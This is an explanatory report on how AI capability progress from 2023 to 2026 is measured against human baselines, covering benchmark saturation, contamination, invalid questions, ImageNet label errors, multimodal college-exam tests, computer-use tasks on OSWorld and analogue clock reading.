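# The Pace of AI Capability Progress, 2023 to 2026: From Image Classification to Reasoning

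## How AI is scored against people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improved quickly between the start of 2023 and the end of 2026, and most of the evidence for how quickly comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and a system's score is the percentage of problems on which its final number matches the answer key. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from chemistry to philosophy.

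A score of 85% is hard to interpret without knowing how people score, so most comparisons include a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark. The crossing is the date on which the best AI score first exceeds that baseline. MMLU's human baseline is 89.8%, and its crossing came at the end of 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra reached 90.04%. The best score usually belongs to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in March 2023, but three years later it was far behind the most capable models.

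Many benchmarks also become saturated within a few years, meaning that top scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates models. MMLU, for example, became too easy to separate two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. They scored about one percentage point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer options per question, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

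Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, which allows the model to recall an answer without working it out. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, flagged as contaminated 45% of the questions in MMLU and 38% of those in ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. A fresh test can help show whether contamination has inflated scores. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote 1,250 new problems to match those in GSM8K in difficulty and number of steps, and kept them unpublished, according to Discover Magazine's *How Leaky Datasets Undermine AI Math Reasoning Claims*. A model that does much worse on the new problems than on GSM8K has probably memorised part of GSM8K.

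### One chart for many tests

The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), puts very different tests on one chart by means of a single division. For each benchmark and each year, its editors take the best AI score and express it as a percentage of the human baseline:

position on the chart = 100 × (best AI score of the year ÷ human baseline)

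A value of 100 means that AI's score equals the human baseline, and 105 means that it is 5% higher. The 2023 scores here come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). On MMLU, AI scored 90.04 against a baseline of 89.8, which gives 100.3. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best system solved 84.3% against a baseline of 90%, which gives 93.7. On Visual Commonsense Reasoning, where a system answers a question about a picture and must also pick the right justification, AI scored 81.6 against 85, which gives 96.0.

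AI passed the human baseline on MMLU by only 0.24 points, or about 34 of 14,000 questions. According to Stanford HAI, changing the wording of the prompt can shift MMLU scores by 4% to 5%, so a different prompt could easily have moved the date AI passed the baseline by months.

The 2024 edition gives four earlier crossings:

| Task | Benchmark on the chart | Year of crossing | Years before 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
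| Image classification | ImageNet | 2015 | 8 |
| Basic reading comprehension | SQuAD 1.1 | 2017 | 6 |
| Visual reasoning (questions about pictures) | VQA | 2020 | 3 |
| Natural language inference (judging which explanation fits a situation) | aNLI | 2021 | 2 |

AI passed the human baseline for image classification in 2015, and all four of these crossings happened before 2023. In the 2024 edition, AI still scored below the human baseline on the harder tasks of competition mathematics and visual commonsense reasoning.

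AI next passed the human baseline in competition mathematics. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reported that AI had overtaken people on several of the tests where they still led a year earlier. Voronoi's *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks*, which redraws that edition's chart, shows AI still below the human baseline on only one of eight tasks, understanding images and text together. Visual commonsense reasoning no longer appears on that chart or the 2026 one, but its absence is not evidence that AI has overtaken people on it.

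By the 2026 edition, whose scores run to early 2026, models had reached or nearly reached the human baseline on three more tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 93% against 81.2% for experts, or 114.5 on the chart. On MMMU, which combines college-level questions with diagrams and tables, the best model scored 88.2%, just below the human baseline of 88.6%. The third test was AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Models were still below the baseline on two tests of longer practical work: OSWorld, in which they operate a computer, and SWE-bench Verified, in which they repair faults in real software. The text beside the chart puts SWE-bench Verified "close to 100%" in 2025, yet the same chapter gives a best score of 76.8% in February 2026. The two figures are consistent only if the higher one is a percentage of a human baseline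 rather than of the problems in the test.

In a talk that Fortune (2025) covered, HAI's executive director, Russell Wald, said that as of 2024 "there are very few task categories where human ability surpasses AI". This is a fair description of the chart but a much less safe one of human work, because the chart includes only tasks for which somebody has built a test with a clear scoring rule and a human score to divide by. The chart has no line for reading an analogue clock, for example. On the ClockBench benchmark in March 2026, the best model read about half the clocks correctly, while people read about 90% correctly.

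### Who the people are

The human baseline depends on which people are tested, although it is held fixed in the division. They can be crowd workers or a panel of professors, and the ImageNet figure comes mostly from one person. MMMU's baseline of 88.6% is the score of the best human expert. If the baseline were, say, 83%, GPT-5.1 would already have passed it in 2025.

Researchers disagree about which people AI should be compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI with the whole range of human abilities, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. On a graduate physics test, such a sample would presumably do little better than guessing, and AI would have surpassed that baseline almost at once. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, instead uses 24 researchers from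 organisations such as Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, each paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Using the best attempt rather than the average raises the baseline, regardless of the participants' expertise.

Both choices are defensible because they suit different questions. The average adult is the more useful comparison for judging whether AI can stand in for an ordinary office worker, and the best of several DeepMind researchers is more useful for judging whether it can advance a science.

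Human scores also depend on the test conditions. On LongBench v2, which tests understanding of very long documents, the best model scored 57.7% and human experts 53.7%, but the experts had only 15 minutes per question, too little time to read a book-length document. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, warns that people who lack time, tools or a reason to try hard will produce an artificially low baseline. It asks developers to describe the conditions of the human test in as much detail as those of the AI test.

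*HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmarks that combine images and text. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, 47 gave a numerical score for it, and only one stated how much time its human participants had. For most tests of this kind, readers therefore cannot work out how far the date when AI overtakes the human baseline would move under fairer conditions.

### Small steps near the top of the scale

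A rise from 90% to 95% looks like a small step on a percentage chart. In terms of mistakes it is large: the system used to get ten questions in a hundred wrong and now gets five wrong. A rise from 40% to 45% covers the same distance on the chart, but it takes the mistakes only from 60 to 55. Odds make the contrast plainer. Going from 90% to 95% changes the odds of a right answer from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, which more than doubles them, while going from 40% to 45% raises them by less than a quarter. (Indices that combine many benchmarks generally work on a scale closer to odds, partly for this reason.)

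On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in late 2024, and the best model of 2025 scored 93%. The AI Index chart shows this as a rise from 108 to 114.5. The share of wrong answers fell by more than 40%, from 12.3% to 7%.

Each test also has a different ceiling on the chart, because no score can exceed 100%. MMLU, with a human baseline of 89.8%, can reach only about 111, whereas GPQA Diamond can reach 123. When a line flattens soon after passing the human baseline, it is often because the test has few questions left that the models get wrong, though it can look as if AI slows down once it reaches human level.

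This argument assumes that the models made the remaining mistakes. If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score about 95%, and the missing points will come from errors in the test.

### Invalid questions

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, searched nine widely used benchmarks for wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording and faults in the automatic grading. The official answer to one GSM8K problem about a carnival is 2,280, but the correct answer is 2,180. In a safety test, a prompt in Australian slang used "bird" to mean a woman, and models that wrote a story about an actual bird scored better. On another GSM8K problem, about the price of popsicles and ice cream, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

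Reading every question by hand would take too long, so the team used the models' own answers to narrow the search. They began from an assumption that most benchmark users already make, that a model's total score sums up its ability. From this they derived a standard formula from educational testing, the Rasch model:

P(model *i* answers question *j* correctly) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the formula holds, abler models are likelier to get every single question right, and success on one question should go together with success on any other. A question that strong models tend to miss and weak models tend to get right breaks the pattern, and the method flags it. The flag proves nothing by itself. A sound question can break the pattern too if it draws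 on a different skill from the rest of the test, and models from different companies share so much training data that they are poor independent witnesses. Experts therefore inspected the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. The last column below divides the number of confirmed faults by the size of the test:

| Benchmark | Questions in the test | Invalid among the 50 most suspicious | Minimum share of the whole test |
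|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 997 | 42 | 4.2% |
| MMLU, five mixed subjects | 565 | 31 | 5.5% |
| ThaiExam | 560 | 26 | 4.6% |
| MedQA | 998 | 23 | 2.3% |
| AIR-Bench | 5,693 | 9 | 0.2% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 261 | 6 | 2.3% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 252 | 6 | 2.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 271 | 2 | 0.7% |

These results are often misreported. Stanford HAI presented the counts in the third column as percentages of invalid questions, "from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K". The 42 is a count out of 50, as the Stanford AI Lab's plain-language account confirms, and those 50 were already the questions that looked worst. Stanford University (2025) wrote in a news item on the same work that "as many as one in twenty" benchmarks are invalid, which resembles the paper's rough figure for the questions in GSM8K alone.

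The minimum shares understate the problem because the team did not check most of the remaining questions. GSM8K has been checked most closely. An earlier group of annotators had marked 88 of its 997 questions as invalid, and the new search added 16, bringing the total to roughly one in ten. When Truong and colleagues also counted grading faults, about 30 of the first 100 questions failed. About 28 of those had a valid question and a correct answer key, but the public leaderboard's grading program had marked correct answers wrong.

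Flaws on this scale can greatly change how models rank. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length before answering, ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the earlier annotators corrected the benchmark and second from the top afterward. But no plausible number of wrong answer keys could explain the large rises in scores, such as the increase in the best MATH score from 6.9% in 2021 to 84.3% in 2023.

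## Image classification: the ImageNet test

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators released in 2009. The ImageNet benchmark uses a small part of the collection. A system receives a photograph and must pick its subject from 1,000 categories, including abacus, burrito and more than a hundred breeds of dog. Each photograph has exactly one official label. Researchers usually report results on a fixed set of 50,000 photographs called the validation set.

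Researchers commonly report two scores. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the system's best guess matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which any of its five best guesses does. The yearly ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, used top-5 because a photograph of a desk often also shows a laptop, a keyboard and a mouse, while the label names only one of them.

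### From 28% error to under 4%

| Year | Best system | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs America and partners | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision, also known as AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Kaiming He and colleagues) | 3.6% |

The breakthrough came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the ImageNet competition with a deep convolutional neural network, which passes an image through many layers of small learned filters. Its error rate was almost ten points lower than the next best team's 26.2%. By 2013 nearly every team used such networks. The winning error rate fell by 29% that year and by more than 40% in each of the next two years, mostly because the networks became deeper.

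### One annotator and 1,500 photographs

The human baseline of 5.1% comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The team built a web page that showed a person one photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example images for each, and asked for five choices. Untrained people did badly, most often because they did not know that the right category was on the list, so the team relied on two people who had practised. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 at about a minute each and got 5.1% wrong, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The other practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, about twice GoogLeNet's rate.

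Only the better result became the baseline. According to a footnote in the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), it represents a single person, not people in general. The baseline is also imprecise, because an error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 images means about 77 mistakes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 4% and 6%. ResNet's 3.6% is below that range, so by the end of 2015 AI was better at this test than the annotator, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

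The human annotator and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of mistakes. More than a third of the annotator's mistakes came from confusing similar animals, such as two breeds of dog, and about a quarter came from overlooking a category. GoogLeNet struggled with photographs with colour filters and with small or thin objects, whereas none of the annotator's mistakes came from failing to recognise a small object.

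*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that AI took only three years, from 2012 to 2015, to go from the level of an untrained person to that of the trained annotator. Reaching the untrained level had taken more than 14 years, counting from an early image-recognition network of 1998. To measure untrained performance, AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of AI progress, had five people (its own researchers and some friends) take the test without training. They scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%.

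Five acquaintances with no time limit are a thin basis for a human range. Setting each person's error rate against the yearly winners shows how much the choice matters:

| Person | Top-5 error | First year in which the best system did better |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest of AI Impacts' five | 26% | 2011 |
| Median of AI Impacts' five | 19% | 2012 |
| Annotator with 100 practice images | 12.0% | 2013 |
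| Strongest of AI Impacts' five | 11% | 2014 |
| Annotator with 500 practice images | 5.1% | 2015 |

The strongest untrained person beat one of the trained annotators, so the two groups overlap. But the dates when models overtook each person all fall within four years, because the models' error was falling so quickly that choosing a very different person for comparison changes the date only a little.

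### The scores of 2022 and 2023

Researchers now mostly compare systems by top-1 accuracy. The best score was 91.0% in 2022, according to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023). That was 27.7 points higher than a decade before, but only 0.1 points higher than in 2021.

The next record, in February 2023, was 0.1 points higher and came from a better optimiser, the rule for adjusting a network's weights during training. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) reports that an optimiser called Lion brought BASIC-L, a model that learns by matching images with text, to 88.3% without any training on ImageNet's labelled examples. After further training of its image network, BASIC-L reached 91.1%.

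*OmniVec* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2023) then reached 92.4% in November. The system has a separate input network for each kind of data (images, video, audio, text, depth maps and 3D scans), and all of these feed one shared network. Srivastava and Sharma first trained it to reconstruct inputs that were mostly hidden (90% for images), then trained it on a series of tasks across the different kinds of data. An image-only network of similar size scored 89.1%, which suggests that the mixture of data mattered more than the size.

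For 2023 as a whole, Stanford HAI reported a relative improvement of 1.54%. Accuracy rose 1.4 points, from 91.0% to 92.4%, about half the average yearly gain of the previous decade. The gains were small because accuracy was near the test's ceiling, and Stanford HAI dropped ImageNet from its 2024 report for that reason.

### How many labels are wrong

The ceiling is well below 100% because many of the labels are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that at least 6% of the validation set was mislabelled. They used an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels and asked crowd workers to check them. The organisers had believed that their labels were almost all correct, as Russakovsky and colleagues found only 5 errors in the 1,500 images they checked.

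Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, went further and relabelled all 50,000 photographs from scratch. Seven trained annotators marked every object from ImageNet's list of categories that a person would notice on first viewing. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the photographs showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed nothing on the list. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. The team traced another, labelled as a Saharan horned viper, to a wildlife biologist in Utah and learned that it shows a sidewinder, a different snake that looks almost the same. The annotators were not experts on animals, so the 12% figure surely contains some errors.

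If this estimate is roughly right, though, a person who named every photograph correctly would score at most about 88% on the original labels. Their actual score would be lower, because they would have to guess which object the label refers to on a third of the photographs. The record-setting systems of 2022 and 2023 scored above 91%, which means they reproduced some of the wrong labels.

According to its published scores, EVA-02, one of the best specialised classifiers, matches 91.3% of the original labels on the photographs that show something from the list. Even if every answer that matched a corrected label on a correctly labelled photograph also matched the original label, those answers would account for all but about 1,370 of the matches. EVA-02 must therefore have given the incorrect original label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 mislabelled photographs, or about a third. Some of these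 will be confusions between lookalikes, such as the two snakes. But with 1,000 categories to choose from, a third is far too many for chance, and the most likely explanation is that EVA-02 learned the habits of ImageNet's labellers from its training images. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) had already found that the gains of then-recent models were much smaller on newly collected labels than on the original ones.

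Many of the hardest images in ImageNet are mislabelled. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 specialised classifiers on the validation set and looked at the 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that no model could name. Label errors are therefore a problem for harder tests built from the images that models get wrong. In one such test, ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers.

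### People and models on corrected labels and new photographs

Correcting the labels also changes the comparison with people. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues spent a year on a fairer comparison. They allowed one guess per photograph and counted a guess as correct if it named any object from the list that was in the photograph, a score called multi-label accuracy. They argued that top-5 accuracy is too generous on fine distinctions. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, for example, so a system that recognises a turtle can name all five and be certain of a match.

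Five people trained for the test with a 400-page labelling guide, 100 example images per category and some help from a dog-show judge. Each then labelled 2,000 photographs, half from the original validation set and half from ImageNetV2. Four of the study's authors had published ImageNetV2 in 2019 after following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could.

| | Original photographs | ImageNetV2 |
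|---|---|---|
| Five trained people, lowest to highest | 91.9% to 97.3% | 91.1% to 96.7% |
| FixRes, the best model tested | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |

On the original photographs, all five people did better than the models of early 2015, by 3% to 9%. Under this scoring, models did not overtake people in 2015, and even in 2020 the best model only matched the middle of the group. People's remaining weakness was dogs. All five misclassified the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. On inanimate objects, all five beat the best model.

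Prior exposure to the photographs cannot explain the result. The five people were the researchers themselves, and three of them had reviewed labels for the same photographs, then stayed away from them for six months. But the other two had never seen the photographs, and both beat the best model on both sets.

By 2022 the best models had probably caught up with the strongest of these people. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), a panel of five examined all 676 apparent mistakes of a large Google model and decided that 298 were correct, unclear or the fault of the label. In one case, the reviewers confirmed the model's answer of "taxi" by identifying a bridge in the background and looking up that city's taxis. The review raised the model's multi-label accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%, just above the best person's 97.3%. The comparison favours the model somewhat,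 because nobody reviewed the people's mistakes in the same way, and the sets of photographs differed. A person would find about 40% of the model's remaining mistakes obviously wrong, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

Every model that Shankar and colleagues tested scored 5 to 8 points lower on the new photographs in ImageNetV2 than on the original ones, while no person's score moved by more than a point. Researchers dispute the cause. According to *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), models look worse on ImageNetV2 largely because more of its photographs contain several correct objects. This must be part of the cause, since the best models lose 11 points in top-1 accuracy but less when any correct object counts. Label errors probably add to the top-1 loss too. Volkov and colleagues found that when two very different models, GPT-5.4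 and SigLIP 2, agree on a photograph, their answer contradicts the corrected ImageNet label 4.7% of the time and the official ImageNetV2 label 11.2% of the time. But Shankar and colleagues had checked the labels by hand and accepted every correct object, and they still found a drop of 5 to 8 points. So at least up to 2020, part of the models' skill was specific to the original photographs.

### General multimodal models as classifiers

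The models that set records on ImageNet were trained on its categories. Multimodal language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which can answer questions about any picture, were not specialised in this way and did poorly at first. *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification* (2025) lists several studies in which such models often did worse than CLIP, an image-and-text model from 2021, at distinguishing fine-grained categories.

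Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, traced much of this weakness to the scoring. A specialised classifier can only choose from the list, whereas a language model writes free text, and somebody has to match that text to a category. Some earlier researchers gave the model a list and counted any answer that was not on it as wrong. Others let the model describe the picture freely and searched the description for the exact name of a category. Kisel and colleagues instead picked the category whose name was closest in meaning to the answer. For the open model LLaVA-OneVision, accuracy on the original labels was 43.4% with strict matching to a list, 52.7% with matching by meaning, and 62.0% when the model could also answer without a list. The model and the pictures were the same each time. (Earlier tests with a handful of multiple-choice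 options had the opposite fault and made the models look too good.)

Wrong labels also hurt general models most, because those models had less chance to learn ImageNet's habits. On 625 relabelled categories, GPT-4o rose from 76.4% to 82.4% while EVA-02 stayed at about 90%, so the gap between them almost halved. That set left out most of the hard animal categories. Volkov and colleagues later tested newer models on all 1,000:

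| Model | Type | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Specialised classifier | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | Image-and-text matcher | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.5% | 74.9% |

In August 2026, general models were still about 14 points behind the best specialised classifier, even on good labels. But on mislabelled photographs that show a single category, GPT-5.4 named the right category 46% of the time, compared with 36% for the specialised EVA-02. General models can also help correct the test's labels. When GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels on difficult photographs, human annotators adopted its answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases.

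Whether AI has overtaken people on ImageNet depends on the photographs, the labels, the number of guesses allowed and the people it is compared with. AI overtook one practised annotator in 2015, on a test that allowed five guesses per photograph and used the original labels. In 2020, with one guess and checked labels, the best of five trained people were still ahead of AI, and all five were ahead on newly collected photographs.

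## Images with text, and using a computer

Multimodal language models can answer written questions about a picture, so researchers can test them on far more than naming its subject. The same ability lets a model operate a computer by interpreting screenshots.

### How a language model takes in a picture

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector (a list of several thousand numbers) and passes the whole sequence of vectors through many layers of computation. To give it sight, developers turn the picture into vectors of the same kind. A common design has three steps:

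1. Software cuts the picture into small squares. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into squares of 14 by 14, gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 squares.
2. An image encoder, which is a separate neural network, turns each square into a vector that describes what is there. Developers usually train the encoder beforehand on huge numbers of captioned pictures, so that its output for a photograph of a dog resembles the output for the words "a dog".
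3. A small connecting network converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the 576 picture vectors and the words of the question as one sequence.

Some companies instead train a single network on text and images from the start, but the images still enter the network as sequences of vectors.

In this design the language model supplies the knowledge and the reasoning. Suppose a question shows a circuit diagram and asks for the current. Once the vectors convey that a 12-volt battery feeds a 4-ohm resistor, the rest is the same as in a written problem. A model that improves at written physics problems will therefore also do better on the diagram, even if its encoder has not changed.

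Better reasoning helps much less when the vectors lack the necessary detail. Many systems shrink large pictures before encoding them, which can make a small label unreadable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the company's GPT-5.3-Codex model rose from 64.7% to 74.0% on a test of operating a computer when it received the screenshots at their original resolution.

### From snapshots to college examinations

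Visual question answering (VQA), a benchmark from 2015, asks short questions about everyday pictures, such as the colour of a bus. Ten people answered each question, and a system gets full credit if at least three of them gave the same answer as it did. In the first version, a system could often score without using the picture, because "tennis" was a good guess for any question about a sport. The 2017 version pairs each question with two similar pictures that have different answers. The first system to pass the human baseline of about 80.8% was AliceMind, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which scored about 81.3% in June 2021. (The AI Index's 2024 edition dates the crossing to 2020, but the winner of that year's VQA competition reached only about 76%.)

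*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) is a much harder test, with 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks. They cover 30 subjects, from art history to electrical engineering. The pictures include charts, maps, medical scans and chemical structures, and most questions have four answer options. When the benchmark came out in November 2023, the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-4V, answered 56% correctly.

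The human experts were final-year college students, who could consult their textbooks but not the internet. Yue and colleagues reported a low, a middle and a high result for them: 76.2%, 82.6% and 88.6%. The date on which AI reached the experts depends on which result counts:

- OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, passed the low result in September 2024 with 78.2%.
- OpenAI's o3 passed the middle result in April 2025 by the company's own measurement (82.9%), but it scored only 80.4% when the testing company Vals AI ran the benchmark. In Vals AI's figures, which Stanford HAI reproduces, the first model above 82.6% was GPT-5.1, in November 2025.
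- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came within 0.4 points of the high result in February 2026, with 88.2%.

A gap of 0.4 points is too small to mean much, and later models have very probably closed it. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting scores on a harder version of the test, MMMU-Pro.

### Answering without looking

Many of MMMU's questions did not require the picture, although *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, describes them as chosen to require it. *MMMU-Pro* (2024) reports that language models could answer some of the questions correctly without seeing the pictures. In some cases the picture was irrelevant. In others a person would have needed it, but a model could use its general knowledge to work out which of the four options was most likely.

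The new version leaves out questions that most of the text-only models tested could answer, and it raises the number of options from four to ten. It also adds a second form of the test in which the question appears inside the picture, as in a screenshot, so the model has to read it there.

A simple formula shows how much the extra options matter. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random among *n* options on the rest:

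expected score = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ *n*

If a model can solve 41% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, it scores 56% with four options, as GPT-4V did, and 47% with ten. The lower odds of guessing correctly can account for a drop of about 9 points at that level, and for less at higher levels. The 2024 models lost between 16.8 and 26.9 points on MMMU-Pro, so most of that loss must have come from the other changes and from options that had been easy to rule out.

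The gap between MMMU and MMMU-Pro scores has since shrunk. GPT-5.2 scored 86.7% on MMMU in Vals AI's test and 79.5% on MMMU-Pro in OpenAI's. Guessing explains nearly 3 points of this gap of about 7. The exact gap is uncertain because the two companies may have run the model differently, but the rise in MMMU scores since 2024 cannot be mainly due to better shortcuts. GPT-5.4 raised the MMMU-Pro score to 81.2% in March 2026.

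### Operating a computer from screenshots

*OSWorld* (2024) tests whether a model can carry out 369 tasks on a real computer, such as editing a document, managing files or moving data from one program to another. The model receives a written task and a screenshot, and replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or some typed text. Software carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a limit, often 100 steps. A script then checks the outcome, for example whether the saved file has the right contents.

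Computer science students completed 72.36% of the tasks and typically needed about two minutes for each. The best system at launch managed about 12%.

| Date | System | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best system at launch | about 12% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 (50 steps) | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S, best of ten attempts | 72.6% |
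| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

Changes to the test and its step limit complicate comparisons over time. In July 2025 XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, released a repaired version called OSWorld-Verified after dealing with more than 300 problems, including ambiguous instructions and websites that had changed. Every score in the table except the first uses this version, but the human figure comes from the original. If some students failed because a task was broken, 72.36% is a little too low for comparison with the later scores. Scores also depend on how many steps a model is allowed. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, lists o3 at 9.1% with 15 steps and 23.0% with 100.

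Stanford HAI's 2026 report gives a best OSWorld score of 66.3%, for Claude Opus 4.5, which puts AI 6 points behind people. The report's OSWorld chart ends in 2025, and by the end of that year one system had already outscored the students. In December, the start-up Simular (2025) announced that Agent S, its framework built around other companies' models, had reached 72.6%. Agent S made ten attempts at each task with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, then selected the best one. A single attempt with Opus 4.5 succeeded 66.0% of the time, which is below the students' score.

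Claude Opus 4.6 became the first single model to exceed the human figure in February 2026. Anthropic reported a score of 72.7%, averaged over five runs, which, like Agent S's score, beat the students by only about one task out of 369. GPT-5.4 followed on March 5 (The Next Web, 2026) with 75.0%, about ten tasks more than the students. On a test of this size, a score near 72% has a margin of error of more than 4 points, so none of these three results is decisive by itself. Later scores are decisive, with Holo3, a specialised model from the French start-up H Company, reaching 80.4% in April and the best framework reaching 90.2% by August.

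Anthropic's February 2026 announcement, *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, acknowledges that the model still lagged behind the most skilled computer users, though it scored about the same as the students. The tasks were also short, and much office work takes longer than two minutes.

OSWorld 2.0 has much longer tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a subset that works offline, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks. Full completion rates, which matter more to anyone who wants to hand over a whole task, are much lower. Steel's leaderboard, *OSWorld 2*, lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% but only 41.7% of tasks fully completed. A newer Simular agent has a partial score of 73.0% and fully completed 28.25% of tasks. The two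 systems are not directly comparable because Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for its run.

### Clocks, dials and scientific figures

Some visual tasks that most people find easy improved much later. In *Lost in Time*, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 62 pictures of analogue clocks and a set of questions about calendars. The reasoning model o1 answered 80% of the calendar questions correctly, compared with 43% for GPT-4o, an older type of model. But o1 read only three of the clocks correctly, and GPT-4o read five. A calendar shows its dates as text, so once a model has read them, it mostly needs arithmetic, and o1 was much better at that. Reading a clock depends on seeing the angles of its thin hands, and o1's better reasoning did not help with this.

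ClockBench has 180 clock designs and four questions about each. Models must read the time and do tasks such as adding hours or turning a hand by a given angle. Some clocks show impossible times, which models are supposed to notice. In the first results, from 2025, the best model read 13.3% of the clocks correctly and people 89.1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. xAI's Grok 4 called 63.3% of the clocks invalid, although only 37 of the 180 were. When a model misread a clock, its median error was between one and three hours, compared with three minutes for people.

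More reasoning sometimes went with worse results. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* lists clock-reading scores of 39.4% for the standard version of Qwen 3-VL, a Chinese open model, and 14.4% for the version that reasons at length. It suggests that reading a clock may require reasoning about the image itself, whereas models reason in text.

Biased training pictures are part of the problem. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever the clock shows, probably because advertisements usually show clocks and watches set to that time. Training on more pictures helped only partly in a study that Stanford HAI describes. After researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images, the models improved on familiar designs but still failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands.

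GPT-5.4 read about half of ClockBench's clocks correctly in March 2026, and the gap between models and people has probably narrowed since. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), a November paper on generating pictures of clocks, uses GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a specialised clock reader to check what time the generated clocks show. Researchers would have been unlikely to choose models from early 2025 for this task.

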